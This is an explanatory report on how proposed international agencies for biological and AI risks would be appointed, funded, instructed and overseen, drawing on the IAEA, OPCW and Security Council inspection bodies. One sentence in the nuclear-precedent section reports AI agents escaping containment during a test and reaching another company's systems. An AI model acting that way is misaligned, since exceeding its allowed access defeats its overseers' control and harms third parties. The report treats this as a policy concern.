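# Who Proposed International Agencies for Biological and AI Risks Would Answer To, and How They Would Fit with Existing Bodies

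## What an international agency is and what it means for it to be accountable

An international agency is an organization that states set up together, usually by treaty, with a permanent staff to do work they would not leave to any one government. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civil nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts their material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the ban on chemical weapons. No international agency checks compliance with the ban on biological weapons, and none oversees frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

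Governments have proposed agencies for both biological and AI risks. Kazakhstan has promoted an International Agency for Biological Security (IABS) for several years. On AI, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared in September, signed by 22 political leaders, including Kazakhstan's president. They asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification (checking whether a state keeps its obligations) and convene states when AI models cross certain capability thresholds. The call is not binding and does not create an agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

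Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussions on a framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to develop it within a year and to put independent oversight in place.

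Most discussion of proposed international agencies for biological and AI risks is about what they would do. Much less is about who they would answer to or what would happen to existing bodies in the same field, though no government can sensibly join an agency without knowing both.

### Why states want agencies for dual-use technology

A dual-use technology, such as virus design, has peaceful uses but can also cause serious harm. In August 2026 Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs talks on strengthening the biological weapons ban, pointed delegates to reports that AI had helped to design viruses not previously seen in nature. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that he described this as both a security problem and a medical opportunity. A virus that kills bacteria might treat an infection that antibiotics cannot, but similar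 skills applied to viruses that infect people might produce a new disease.

For AI, the clearest example is software that finds security flaws. An engineer who wants to repair a hospital's network and a criminal who wants to break into it both have to find the flaw first. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, reserve advanced cyber capabilities for users whose identity they have verified, monitor those users, and can revoke their access.

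Company controls of this sort explain part of the demand for an agency. Each developer decides for itself who counts as a trusted user, and a model built in one country may run on servers in another and serve customers everywhere. National controls, by contrast, reach too far. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all users for 18 days. Other governments also want a share of the benefits. At the Barbados summit, Xinhua reported, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

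The obvious precedent is the IAEA, which both promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not turn it to military use. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that the agency's methods do not transfer to AI. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave measurable traces that inspectors can find, whereas AI is software with many uses. Writing in June 2023, Afina and Lewis also saw no hard scientific evidence of catastrophic risk from AI, and preferred an agency that gathers evidence to one that inspects. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The UN's scientific panel on AI counted the incident among the clearest warnings yet of a path to losing human control. It weakens the paper's argument about evidence, but not its argument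 that nuclear inspection methods do not transfer to AI.

Biology has the same difficulty. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, explain that the ban depends on what someone uses a thing for and does not list forbidden items or amounts, so counting materials cannot settle whether a state complies. This matters for accountability because a finding about purpose relies much more on judgement than a measurement of uranium, which a second inspector can repeat. A government that dislikes the finding will ask who appointed the people who made it.

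### Five questions about accountability

An accountability line is the chain by which one body appoints, instructs, pays, reviews and, if need be, dismisses or closes another. To trace it for any agency, one can ask:

1. Who appoints the head?
2. Who gives instructions?
3. Who pays?
4. Who receives the reports?
5. Who can change or end the mandate?

An agency may be accountable to different bodies for different matters. The UN Secretariat, the permanent staff under the Secretary-General, is an example. Under the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council (Article 97). Five of the Council's fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and can each veto any decision that is not procedural, so any of them can block a candidate.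 They have no veto over the budget. The Assembly decides the budget and how to divide its cost among the members (Article 17) by a two-thirds majority. The Secretary-General reports to the Assembly every year. Amending the Charter requires the agreement of two thirds of all members, including all five permanent members of the Council (Article 108).

People use "independent" loosely when they discuss who can give an agency instructions. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to seek or receive instructions from any government. Yet under Article 98 the Secretary-General performs the functions that the General Assembly, the Security Council and other UN organs assign. The Secretariat is therefore independent of any single government but answerable to governments when they decide together. An agency can be independent in this sense and still have very little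 freedom.

International agencies are funded by assessed and voluntary contributions. An assessed contribution is what each member owes under an agreed scale, and a UN member that falls two full years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly (UN Charter, Article 19). A voluntary contribution is whatever a donor chooses to give, often for a purpose the donor names. Because donors can stop giving without breaking any obligation, they can easily use the threat of stopping to influence an agency.

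Receiving an agency's reports is the weakest way to hold it accountable. The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) may obtain regular reports from agencies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and send the General Assembly its observations on them (Article 64), but it cannot make the agency act on those observations. Reports matter more when the recipient can act on them, as when an agency formally reports a suspected or established breach to the Security Council or General Assembly, which is called a referral.

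### The legal forms on offer

A subsidiary organ is the quickest form of agency to create, because a UN organ can set one up by its own decision and no state has to ratify anything. The General Assembly may do this under Article 22 of the UN Charter, and the Security Council under Article 29. The parent organ sets the mandate and can end it. In the Security Council, nine votes are enough for a procedural decision, but a mandate to investigate or bind governments is hard to treat as procedural, so a permanent member could veto it. A permanent member can also veto the closure of an organ that has no expiry date. Since the Assembly approves the UN budget, the Council may create an organ whose regular funding it does not control.

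A specialized agency is much more independent of the UN. States create it by a separate treaty, and it then makes an agreement with ECOSOC, which the Assembly must approve (Articles 57 and 63). WHO is one, and so is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which Afina and Lewis suggested as a possible base for an AI agency. The UN describes the specialized agencies as autonomous, with both assessed and voluntary funding. It may recommend how they should coordinate their work, and the Assembly may examine their administrative budgets, but only to make recommendations. Article 57 covers agencies in "economic, social, cultural, educational, health, and related fields". Security is not on that list, so an agency that mainly inspected for weapons would not fit this category well.

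The IAEA and the OPCW are independent treaty organizations. Each has its own members and a relationship agreement with the UN, a treaty covering reporting and cooperation. UNGM's *The UN System Organizations* says these agreements resemble those of the specialized agencies in many ways but do not refer to Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter. Their terms vary a good deal. According to the notes on the *UN System Chart* (2015), the IAEA and the OPCW report to both the Security Council and the General Assembly, while the World Trade Organization, also independent, has no duty to report to the Assembly.

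Governments can also choose something smaller than an agency. One option is an office inside the UN Secretariat, such as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which is part of the Secretary-General's staff. Another is a treaty support unit, a small team that services a treaty's meetings and has no power to inspect or judge. The biological weapons treaty has one, the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), which UNODA houses in Geneva.

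They can also work outside the UN, as in the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. Littlewood and Lentzos report that since 2016 more than 20 states have funded over 311 projects through it, worth more than $1.6 billion. By comparison, in the treaty talks they describe, states were struggling to agree on whether to add a handful of staff to the ISU.

The table gives the usual answers for each form. Founding texts can depart from them.

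| Legal form | Who appoints the head | Who gives instructions | Who pays | Who receives reports | Who can change or end the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary organ of the Security Council | The Council, or the Secretary-General at its request | The Council | UN members through the UN budget; sometimes donors | The Council | The Council, subject to the veto |
| Specialized agency | Its member states | Its member states, through their assembly and governing council | Its member states; donors | Its member states; ECOSOC | Its member states, by amending its treaty |
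| Independent treaty organization | Its member states | Its member states, through their assembly and governing council | Its member states; donors | Its member states; UN organs that the relationship agreement names | Its member states, by amending its treaty |
| Office in the UN Secretariat | The Secretary-General | The Secretary-General, within mandates from UN organs | UN members through the UN budget; donors | The Secretary-General and the Assembly | The Assembly; the Secretary-General for internal organization |
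| Treaty support unit | The organization that houses it | The states parties (the states bound by the treaty) | The states parties; donors | The states parties | The states parties |
| Body outside the UN | Its founders or members | Its founders or members | Its founders, members or donors | Whomever its founders choose | Its founders or members |

A governing council, in the table's sense, is the smaller elected group of states that supervises an agency between full meetings.

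On these five questions, the specialized agency and the independent treaty organization are nearly alike, and both differ more from an organ of the Security Council. UN members must carry out the Council's decisions (Article 25), and their Charter duties override their other treaties (Article 103), so the Council can impose obligations in support of its organ even on states that never wanted it. A treaty agency covers only the states that join, and joining can be slow. The Council of Europe, an organization of 46 states, adopted a convention on AI in 2024 after two years of work. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reported that the European Union and 11 non-member states also took part in that work. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force. By September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*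 (2026), only the European Union had deposited one, and the conference of parties that is to monitor the convention could not begin work.

### The treaty that a biological agency would serve

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already covers biological weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Under Article I, states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain these weapons, whereas the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only their use. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 states parties, nearly every country in the world.

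The BWC lacks an organization and any formal system of verification. States began negotiating a protocol to add verification in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The treaty's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the one in 2022 set up the working group that Meyer chairs. The group decides by consensus. Its last session is planned for 7–11 December 2026, and the next review conference is due in 2027. CBW Events cautions against dismissing the treaty as weak, because biological weapons have not spread in the way many commentators feared and the BWC played a major part in that.

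Without an agency, states must work through four articles. Article V commits them to consult one another, directly or in a wider meeting, and to cooperate in solving problems that arise under the treaty, but it provides no inspectors to establish who is right.

Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention allows a state that suspects a breach to ask the Security Council to investigate, and obliges every party to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. However, any permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement (Article 27), but not when it votes on sanctions or force. In 2022 Russia took accusations of biological weapons activity by the United States and Ukraine to the Council, which rejected them.

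Under Article VII, parties promise to help any party that a violation has exposed to danger, once the Council decides that the danger exists. A victim could therefore wait for help while the Council argued. Kazakhstan (2024) drafted a clause that would let members of its proposed agency request assistance through the agency before the Council had decided.

Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention commits states to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and gives them a right to take part in it. Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons. A fermenter or a pathogen sample may fall under either article, depending on what the recipient intends to do with it.

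AI has no comparable global treaty to which states could attach an agency. They would have to negotiate a new treaty, give the task to an existing organization, or have a UN organ create a new body.

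## Agencies that answer to their member states: the nuclear and chemical models

The IAEA and the OPCW are the best-established independent treaty organizations with inspectors. In each, the member states act through a conference of all members and a governing council, which together choose a director-general to run the secretariat. Neither agency has much power to punish a state that breaks the rules, so both have to turn to the Security Council for that.

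### The organs and how they vote

The rules come from the IAEA Statute, signed in 1956, and Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the treaty that created the OPCW.

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Full conference | General Conference: all members, every year, one vote each | Conference of the States Parties: all members, every year, one vote each |
| Vote in the conference | Simple majority; two thirds for financial questions, amendments and suspending a member | Consensus if possible; after a 24-hour delay, two thirds of those present and voting |
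| Governing council | Board of Governors, 35 seats | Executive Council, 41 seats |
| Vote in the council | Simple majority of those present and voting; two thirds for the budget | Two thirds of all members on matters of substance |
| Director-general | The Board appoints and the conference approves; four years, no limit on terms | The conference appoints on the Council's recommendation; four years, renewable once |

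The IAEA's Board has more power over its agency than the OPCW's Executive Council. The Board carries out the agency's functions, and the director-general works under its authority and control. The IAEA's General Conference can debate anything, but it can mostly only make recommendations, and it has to send a budget it dislikes back to the Board. In the OPCW, the conference of all member states is the principal organ. It can issue guidelines to the Council and the secretariat, and the Council is responsible to it. A small state without a seat on the Board or the Council therefore has more say in the OPCW than in the IAEA.

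The rules for seats on the IAEA's Board favour states with advanced nuclear industries. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has no state among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. It can choose the same states every time. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, mostly by regional quota. The OPCW fills all 41 seats on its Executive Council by region: ten for Western Europe and associated states, nine each for Africa and Asia, seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, five for Eastern Europe, and one that alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. As a rule, 16 of the 41 go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. Neither system gives any state a veto.

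If ten of the 35 members of the IAEA's Board abstain, the Board can pass a decision by 13 votes to 12. In the OPCW's Council, 28 members must vote in favour however many abstain, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and 14 members can block a decision by doing either.

The OPCW reverses this for challenge inspections, in which one party demands a short-notice inspection on another's territory. According to OPCW's *Executive Council*, stopping one takes three quarters of the Council, or 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if the Council is deadlocked. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether the rule would hold under pressure.

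Both treaties forbid the director-general and staff to take instructions from any government, as the UN Charter does for the Secretariat.

### What the agencies owe the UN

The IAEA's relationship agreement with the United Nations took effect in November 1957. It recognizes the agency as autonomous but requires it to report to the General Assembly every year and to tell the Security Council when its work raises a question of peace and security (IAEA, *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations*, 1959). The agency must report any case of non-compliance to both bodies. It must also give the Council any information or assistance the Council requests to maintain peace.

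Beyond that, the UN has little control over the agency. The agency must consider UN resolutions that concern it but need not follow them. It sends its budget to the General Assembly, which can only make recommendations on administrative matters. The Secretary-General may attend Board meetings but has no vote.

The negotiators also had to decide how far the new agency would displace the UN in its field. An early draft called the IAEA "primarily responsible" for international work on peaceful atomic energy. The negotiators deleted "primarily" and recorded an understanding that the agency would have "the leading position". The UN kept its own rights in the field. Both organizations promised to avoid duplication, but neither was given the power to decide which should give way if their work overlapped.

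The OPCW's agreement with the UN, which the General Assembly approved in *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2001), calls the organization "independent, autonomous". But its director-general needs a mandate from the Executive Council to report to the Assembly and the Security Council, and the reports go through the Secretary-General. The director-general also needs a mandate to give the Security Council information in person. The IAEA's agreement sets no such condition, and its head can accept an invitation from the Security Council directly. Fourteen states on the OPCW's Executive Council can block a decision, so they could stop the director-general from raising an alarm at the UN.

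The agreement also covers suspected chemical weapons use in a country outside the treaty. If the Secretary-General asks for the OPCW's resources in such a case, the OPCW must provide them.

### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

The IAEA's inspections are part of a system called safeguards, which also includes declarations and material accounts. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept them. Under Article XII of the Statute, a suspected breach goes through these steps:

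1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the director-general.
2. The director-general passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred and calls on the state to remedy it.
4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
5. The Security Council decides whether to act.

The agency controls the reports and the Board's vote, but not what the Security Council does. Access depends in practice on the state under inspection. Under the Statute, the director-general may not withhold an inspectors' report, and the Board "shall" report non-compliance. But the Statute sets no deadline, and governments have treated the timing as a political choice.

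The OPCW's procedure leaves more room for negotiation. The secretariat reports to the Executive Council any doubts it cannot resolve with the state concerned. The Council consults that state and can set a deadline for it to fix the problem. If this fails, the Council can take the case to the full conference. Under Article XII of the CWC, the conference may restrict the state's rights in the organization, recommend collective measures to the other parties, or refer a particularly grave case to the UN. If a case is both grave and urgent, the Council must refer it directly to the UN.

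The conference used Article XII in April 2021 to suspend some of Syria's rights, after OPCW investigators attributed chemical attacks to the Syrian air force. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, the vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Only yes and no votes count, so the majority was 85 per cent, although fewer than half of the 193 members voted in favour.

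### Iran's two referrals

Iran has gone through the IAEA's procedure twice, with very different results. In 2002 and 2003 it emerged that Iran had hidden work on uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or, at higher levels, material for bombs. The agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006.

| Date | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstained |
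|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Iran is in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Referral to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran must provide information and access | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Iran must account for its uranium and admit inspectors | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Referral to the Security Council and General Assembly | 23 | 3 | 8 |

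Under the OPCW's rule, which requires two thirds of all members, each of these decisions would have needed 24 votes, and only the 2006 referral would have passed.

Russia and China voted for that referral. The Security Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with the agency, and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran did not comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A 2015 deal suspended those sanctions in return for limits on Iran's programme.

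The second case began with undeclared nuclear material at several sites. The IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. This time Russia and China voted against. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in. On the day of the vote, Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on 13 June. They never got there. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location in November 2026. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation.

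UN sanctions returned before the Board made any new referral. Under the 2015 deal's "snapback" provision, the old sanctions would return 30 days after a participant complained of a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto further relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025. Russia and China reject the move as invalid. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) sets out their argument that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025, when the resolution behind the deal reached its scheduled end.

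Israel National News' *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point* reports that Iran agreed with the IAEA in September 2025 to resume inspections, then declared the agreement void because sanctions had returned. By January 2026 inspectors had visited all 13 declared facilities that the strikes had spared, but not the bombed sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. They had not verified Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, an estimated 440.9 kilograms, for at least seven months, although the agency's guidance calls for monthly checks. Rafael Grossi, the director-general, warned that he might have to declare Iran in non-compliance, though under the Statute that decision belongs to the Board.

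The Board's resolution of June 2026 did not include a referral, though Western officials had discussed one, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. The Arms Control Association says a finding of non-compliance over the refusal of access came in the same month. An interim agreement between the United States and Iran then assigned the IAEA to supervise work on Iran's nuclear material. In Free Press Journal's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, Grossi argues that supervision would require inspections. Iran's foreign ministry said it had scheduled no visits to the bombed sites.

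The IAEA board finally referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026. In Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any action.

Events over the next few weeks largely confirmed what he had said. On 10 September Russia's ambassador told the Security Council that Moscow would not allow sanctions on Iran "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A week later Russia and China vetoed a US draft resolution to extend the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions. The draft had 11 votes in favour and two abstentions. The Russian delegation maintained that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue,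 according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The sanctions committee had no chair, and diplomats told The National that Russia and China had turned down eight candidates for the panel.

*UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (Anews, 2026) reports that on 27 October the Council voted to adopt the agenda for a meeting on Iran, again by 11 to 2 with two abstentions. Russia and China opposed it but could not block it this time, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Grossi told the Council that his inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant. In November he proposed a step-by-step return of inspectors, but Libnanews found no sign that Iran had accepted a timetable.

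### The removal of José Bustani

In Iran's case, governments disputed an agency's findings but left its head in place. The OPCW's first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, lost his post eighteen months after he signed the relationship agreement with the UN in October 2000. He had taken office in 1997, and the member states had reappointed him unanimously earlier in 2000, a year before his first term ended.

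The United States led the campaign against Bustani, accusing him of mismanaging the organization and acting without consulting its members. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the CWC, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was making its case against the Iraqi government. The United States, which owed 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget, also made clear that it might withhold its money if he stayed.

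A US motion of no confidence in Bustani failed in the Executive Council in March 2002. It won 17 of the 28 votes it needed, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called for a special session of the full conference, where abstentions do not count. On 22 April the conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so about a third of the member states voted for his removal.

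Article VIII of the CWC sets out how to appoint a director-general but not how to dismiss one. Bustani challenged his dismissal from the OPCW before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In Judgment No. 2232, of July 2003, the tribunal set the dismissal aside. It reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an agency's head only if the appointing body cannot end it at will. It awarded him the pay he had lost for the rest of his term and €50,000 in moral damages. It did not reinstate him, because he had not asked for that and his successor had been in office for a year.

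So the law protected Bustani's salary and reputation but not his independence when it mattered. The ban on taking instructions didn't help, because states could remove him without instructing him. A treaty for a new agency could reduce this danger fairly easily by listing the grounds for dismissal, giving the head a hearing, and requiring two thirds of all members to agree, a threshold that would have kept Bustani in office.

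Reliance on large contributors' money would be harder to deal with, but their threats do not always work. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, who had publicly doubted US claims about Iraq's nuclear programme. It found little support and dropped its opposition. The OPCW limits its head to two terms, which removes one source of pressure during the second term because the head cannot be reappointed.

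### The case for and against this model

Supporters can point out that these agencies do much of their work without needing the great powers' permission. Grossi told the Security Council that IAEA inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year, at over 1,400 facilities and other locations, and had drawn conclusions about 179 states. Russia and China could not stop the Board from censuring Iran. Similarly, the *International Organizations Monograph* (2021) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, concluded that two-thirds voting at the OPCW had let Russia delay the organization's work but not halt it.

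Critics answer that a council without a veto still consists of governments, and that a majority of them can use it against an opponent. In a joint statement on the referral, Iran, Russia and China said it lacked a legal basis and risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". The United States, one of the four governments that drafted the resolution, had bombed some of the sites that Iran was now refusing to open. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to his counterparts on the Board to remind them that the attacks of June 2025 had come less than a day after its previous finding. He asked whether the agency was again giving political cover for force.

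That complaint has some substance. Any state deciding whether to admit inspectors will have noticed the timing, though it does not show that the Board's vote caused the attacks. The complaint is weaker against the inspectors, who reported that they could not get into the sites. Iran did not deny this, and its ambassador to the IAEA said that safe access was "materially impossible" because of the strikes. As Libnanews points out, a failure to verify does not prove that Iran has diverted anything. The dispute is mostly about who is to blame and what should follow, which are questions for governments.

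A biological agency, whose findings would turn on purpose, could not count on even that much agreement about the facts.

Dependence on the Security Council is the more serious weakness. Both agencies can impose penalties themselves, but these are mild. The IAEA can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of materials it has supplied, and suspend a member's rights. A state determined to build a weapon could tolerate all three. Referring a case to the General Assembly avoids the veto, but the Assembly can only recommend action.

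This is arguably a fault of the Security Council and not of the agencies. When the permanent members agreed in 2006, the same procedure produced binding sanctions within the year. That example is not very reassuring, though, since an agency is most useful when the great powers disagree about the facts.

The snapback suggests a better reply, which is to agree on penalties in advance and have them take effect unless the Council votes to stop them. This allowed sanctions to take effect in 2025 despite the Russian and Chinese vetoes. Britain's ambassador maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member, but Russia and China refuse to recognize them, and both have been able to keep the committee that should oversee them from working. Even when such a rule prevents a state from blocking a decision, the state can still refuse to help carry it out.

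## Answering to the Security Council: Kazakhstan's biological agency and the record of such bodies

The IAEA and the OPCW turn to the Security Council only when they have exhausted their own powers. Kazakhstan first proposed a biological agency that would answer to the Council from the start, but dropped that idea from its later drafts. The record of the Council's own inspectors and investigators suggests that Kazakhstan was right to drop it.

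### A specialized agency under the Council

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev proposed the agency to the General Assembly on 23 September 2020, as one of five ideas for responding to the COVID-19 pandemic. He called for a "special multilateral body" based on the BWC and "accountable to the UN Security Council", according to The Trench's *Biological weapons*, a commentary on the speech. Kazakh diplomats had no further details at the time.

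Kazakhstan's *Concept note on the creation of an International Agency for Biological Safety* (2021) proposed an agency that would inspect, assess new biotechnologies for military uses, run an export control system and check that biological programmes were peaceful. Kazakhstan wanted the agency to answer to the Security Council because the Council has the main responsibility for peace and security. Kazakhstan also wanted a competent body to deal with accusations like those then circulating about the origin of the COVID-19 virus. The note changed Tokayev's earlier term, "special multilateral body", to "specialized agency", which has a fixed meaning in UN law.

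A specialized agency cannot be accountable to the Security Council in any strong sense, because it answers to its own member states and makes its agreement with the UN through ECOSOC. The Council can control a subsidiary organ, but a subsidiary organ has no member states of its own. An agency that took orders from both its members and the Council would need a rule for when the two disagreed, and the concept note did not include one.

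Article 48 of the UN Charter provides a looser link, since it requires UN members to carry out the Council's decisions both directly and through the international agencies they belong to. The Council can therefore get an agency to act by binding the agency's members, without appointing anyone or approving a budget.

Elsewhere in the same note, Kazakhstan described an organization modelled on the IAEA, tied to the UN by a special agreement and sending periodic reports to the Council and the Assembly. Such a body would be an independent treaty organization. The note did not specify who would appoint the agency's head, give it instructions or close it, so "accountable" may have meant only that the agency would send reports. The Trench had already asked Kazakhstan to clarify the phrase and warned that many people saw the Council's existing role in the BWC as an obstacle because the Council's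 actions were unpredictable.

There is still a good argument for real accountability to the Council. A treaty agency can inspect only the states that join it, and a government with a secret weapons programme has a strong reason to stay out. The Council can order a state to admit inspectors whether or not the state agrees. It did this in Iraq, where inspectors uncovered a biological weapons programme.

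### Inspectors in Iraq

The Council has created several bodies to investigate weapons programmes or monitor related sanctions. These are the votes that began and ended four of these bodies.

| Date | Proposal before the Council | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 1991 | Create UNSCOM for Iraq | 12 | 1 | 2 | Adopted |
| 17 December 1999 | Replace UNSCOM with UNMOVIC | 11 | 0 | 4 | Adopted |
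| 29 June 2007 | Close UNMOVIC | 14 | 0 | 1 | Adopted |
| 7 August 2015 | Create the Joint Investigative Mechanism for Syria | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| 24 October 2017 | Renew the Syria mechanism for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November 2017 | Renew the Syria mechanism for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 17 November 2017 | Renew the Syria mechanism for 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russian veto |
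| 12 June 2009 | Create the North Korea panel of experts | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| 28 March 2024 | Renew the North Korea panel for a year | 13 | 1 | 1 | Russian veto |

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) as part of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles under UNSCOM's supervision, and gave the nuclear inspections to the IAEA. The Secretary-General appointed the commission's chairman, who reported to the Council, and governments lent most of the inspectors. Economic sanctions were to stay in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied.

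UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 48 long-range missiles. It also investigated biological weapons, which Iraq denied for four years that it had ever produced. Inspectors then traced imports of about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria, far more than Iraq's hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. After the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, it admitted that it had also loaded them into bombs and missile warheads. Iraq had passed off its main production plant, Al Hakam, as an animal feed factory. The inspectors had it demolished in 1996.

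This qualifies the point that a ban based on purpose cannot be verified by counting materials, because a quantity that no civilian use could explain was strong evidence of purpose. But UNSCOM could demand documents, interview scientists and go almost anywhere, and no government has accepted such powers under the BWC.

The commission lost influence over Iraq as the Security Council's permanent members disagreed about sanctions. Russia, France and China wanted to ease them, but Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said in 1997 that Iraq's compliance on weapons would not be enough to lift them. The United States could veto any resolution to lift them, so Iraq had less to gain from cooperating. In December 1998 the commission's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was obstructing his work and withdrew his staff, and the United States and Britain began bombing within hours. UNSCOM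 never went back. Weeks after the bombing, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's operations to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders.

The Council tried to correct this with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees paid from Iraqi oil revenue. The Council also had to approve the chairman. Russia, France and China objected to the Secretary-General's first choice, Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997. The members settled on Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA.

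Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002, when the Council unanimously demanded access and the United States was threatening war. In less than four months the commission carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and supervised the destruction of about 70 of them. It found no evidence that Iraq had revived its chemical or biological programmes. The inspectors left in March 2003, days before an invasion that the Council had not authorized. American-led search teams later found no stockpiles either.

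The Council's inspectors were good at their job, but the permanent members could ignore them. UNMOVIC then stayed open for four years with no inspections to carry out, because its mandate had no expiry date and the Council did not agree to close it until 2007.

### Investigators in Syria and experts on North Korea

The later bodies did have expiry dates. The OPCW's mission in Syria could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In Resolution 2235 the Council created the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible, under a three-person panel appointed by the Secretary-General. Its mandate was for one year, and the Council renewed it once. The mechanism attributed two attacks to the Islamic State group and four to Syrian government forces, including the sarin attack that killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

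Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the mechanism's second renewal two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out, saying that the Council should read the report first. After the report was released, Russia rejected its findings and vetoed renewal twice more. A Russian-drafted alternative that would have changed the mechanism's working methods won only four votes. Kazakhstan, then an elected member of the Council, abstained on the first vetoed draft. Three years later, its president proposed a biological agency that would answer to the Council.

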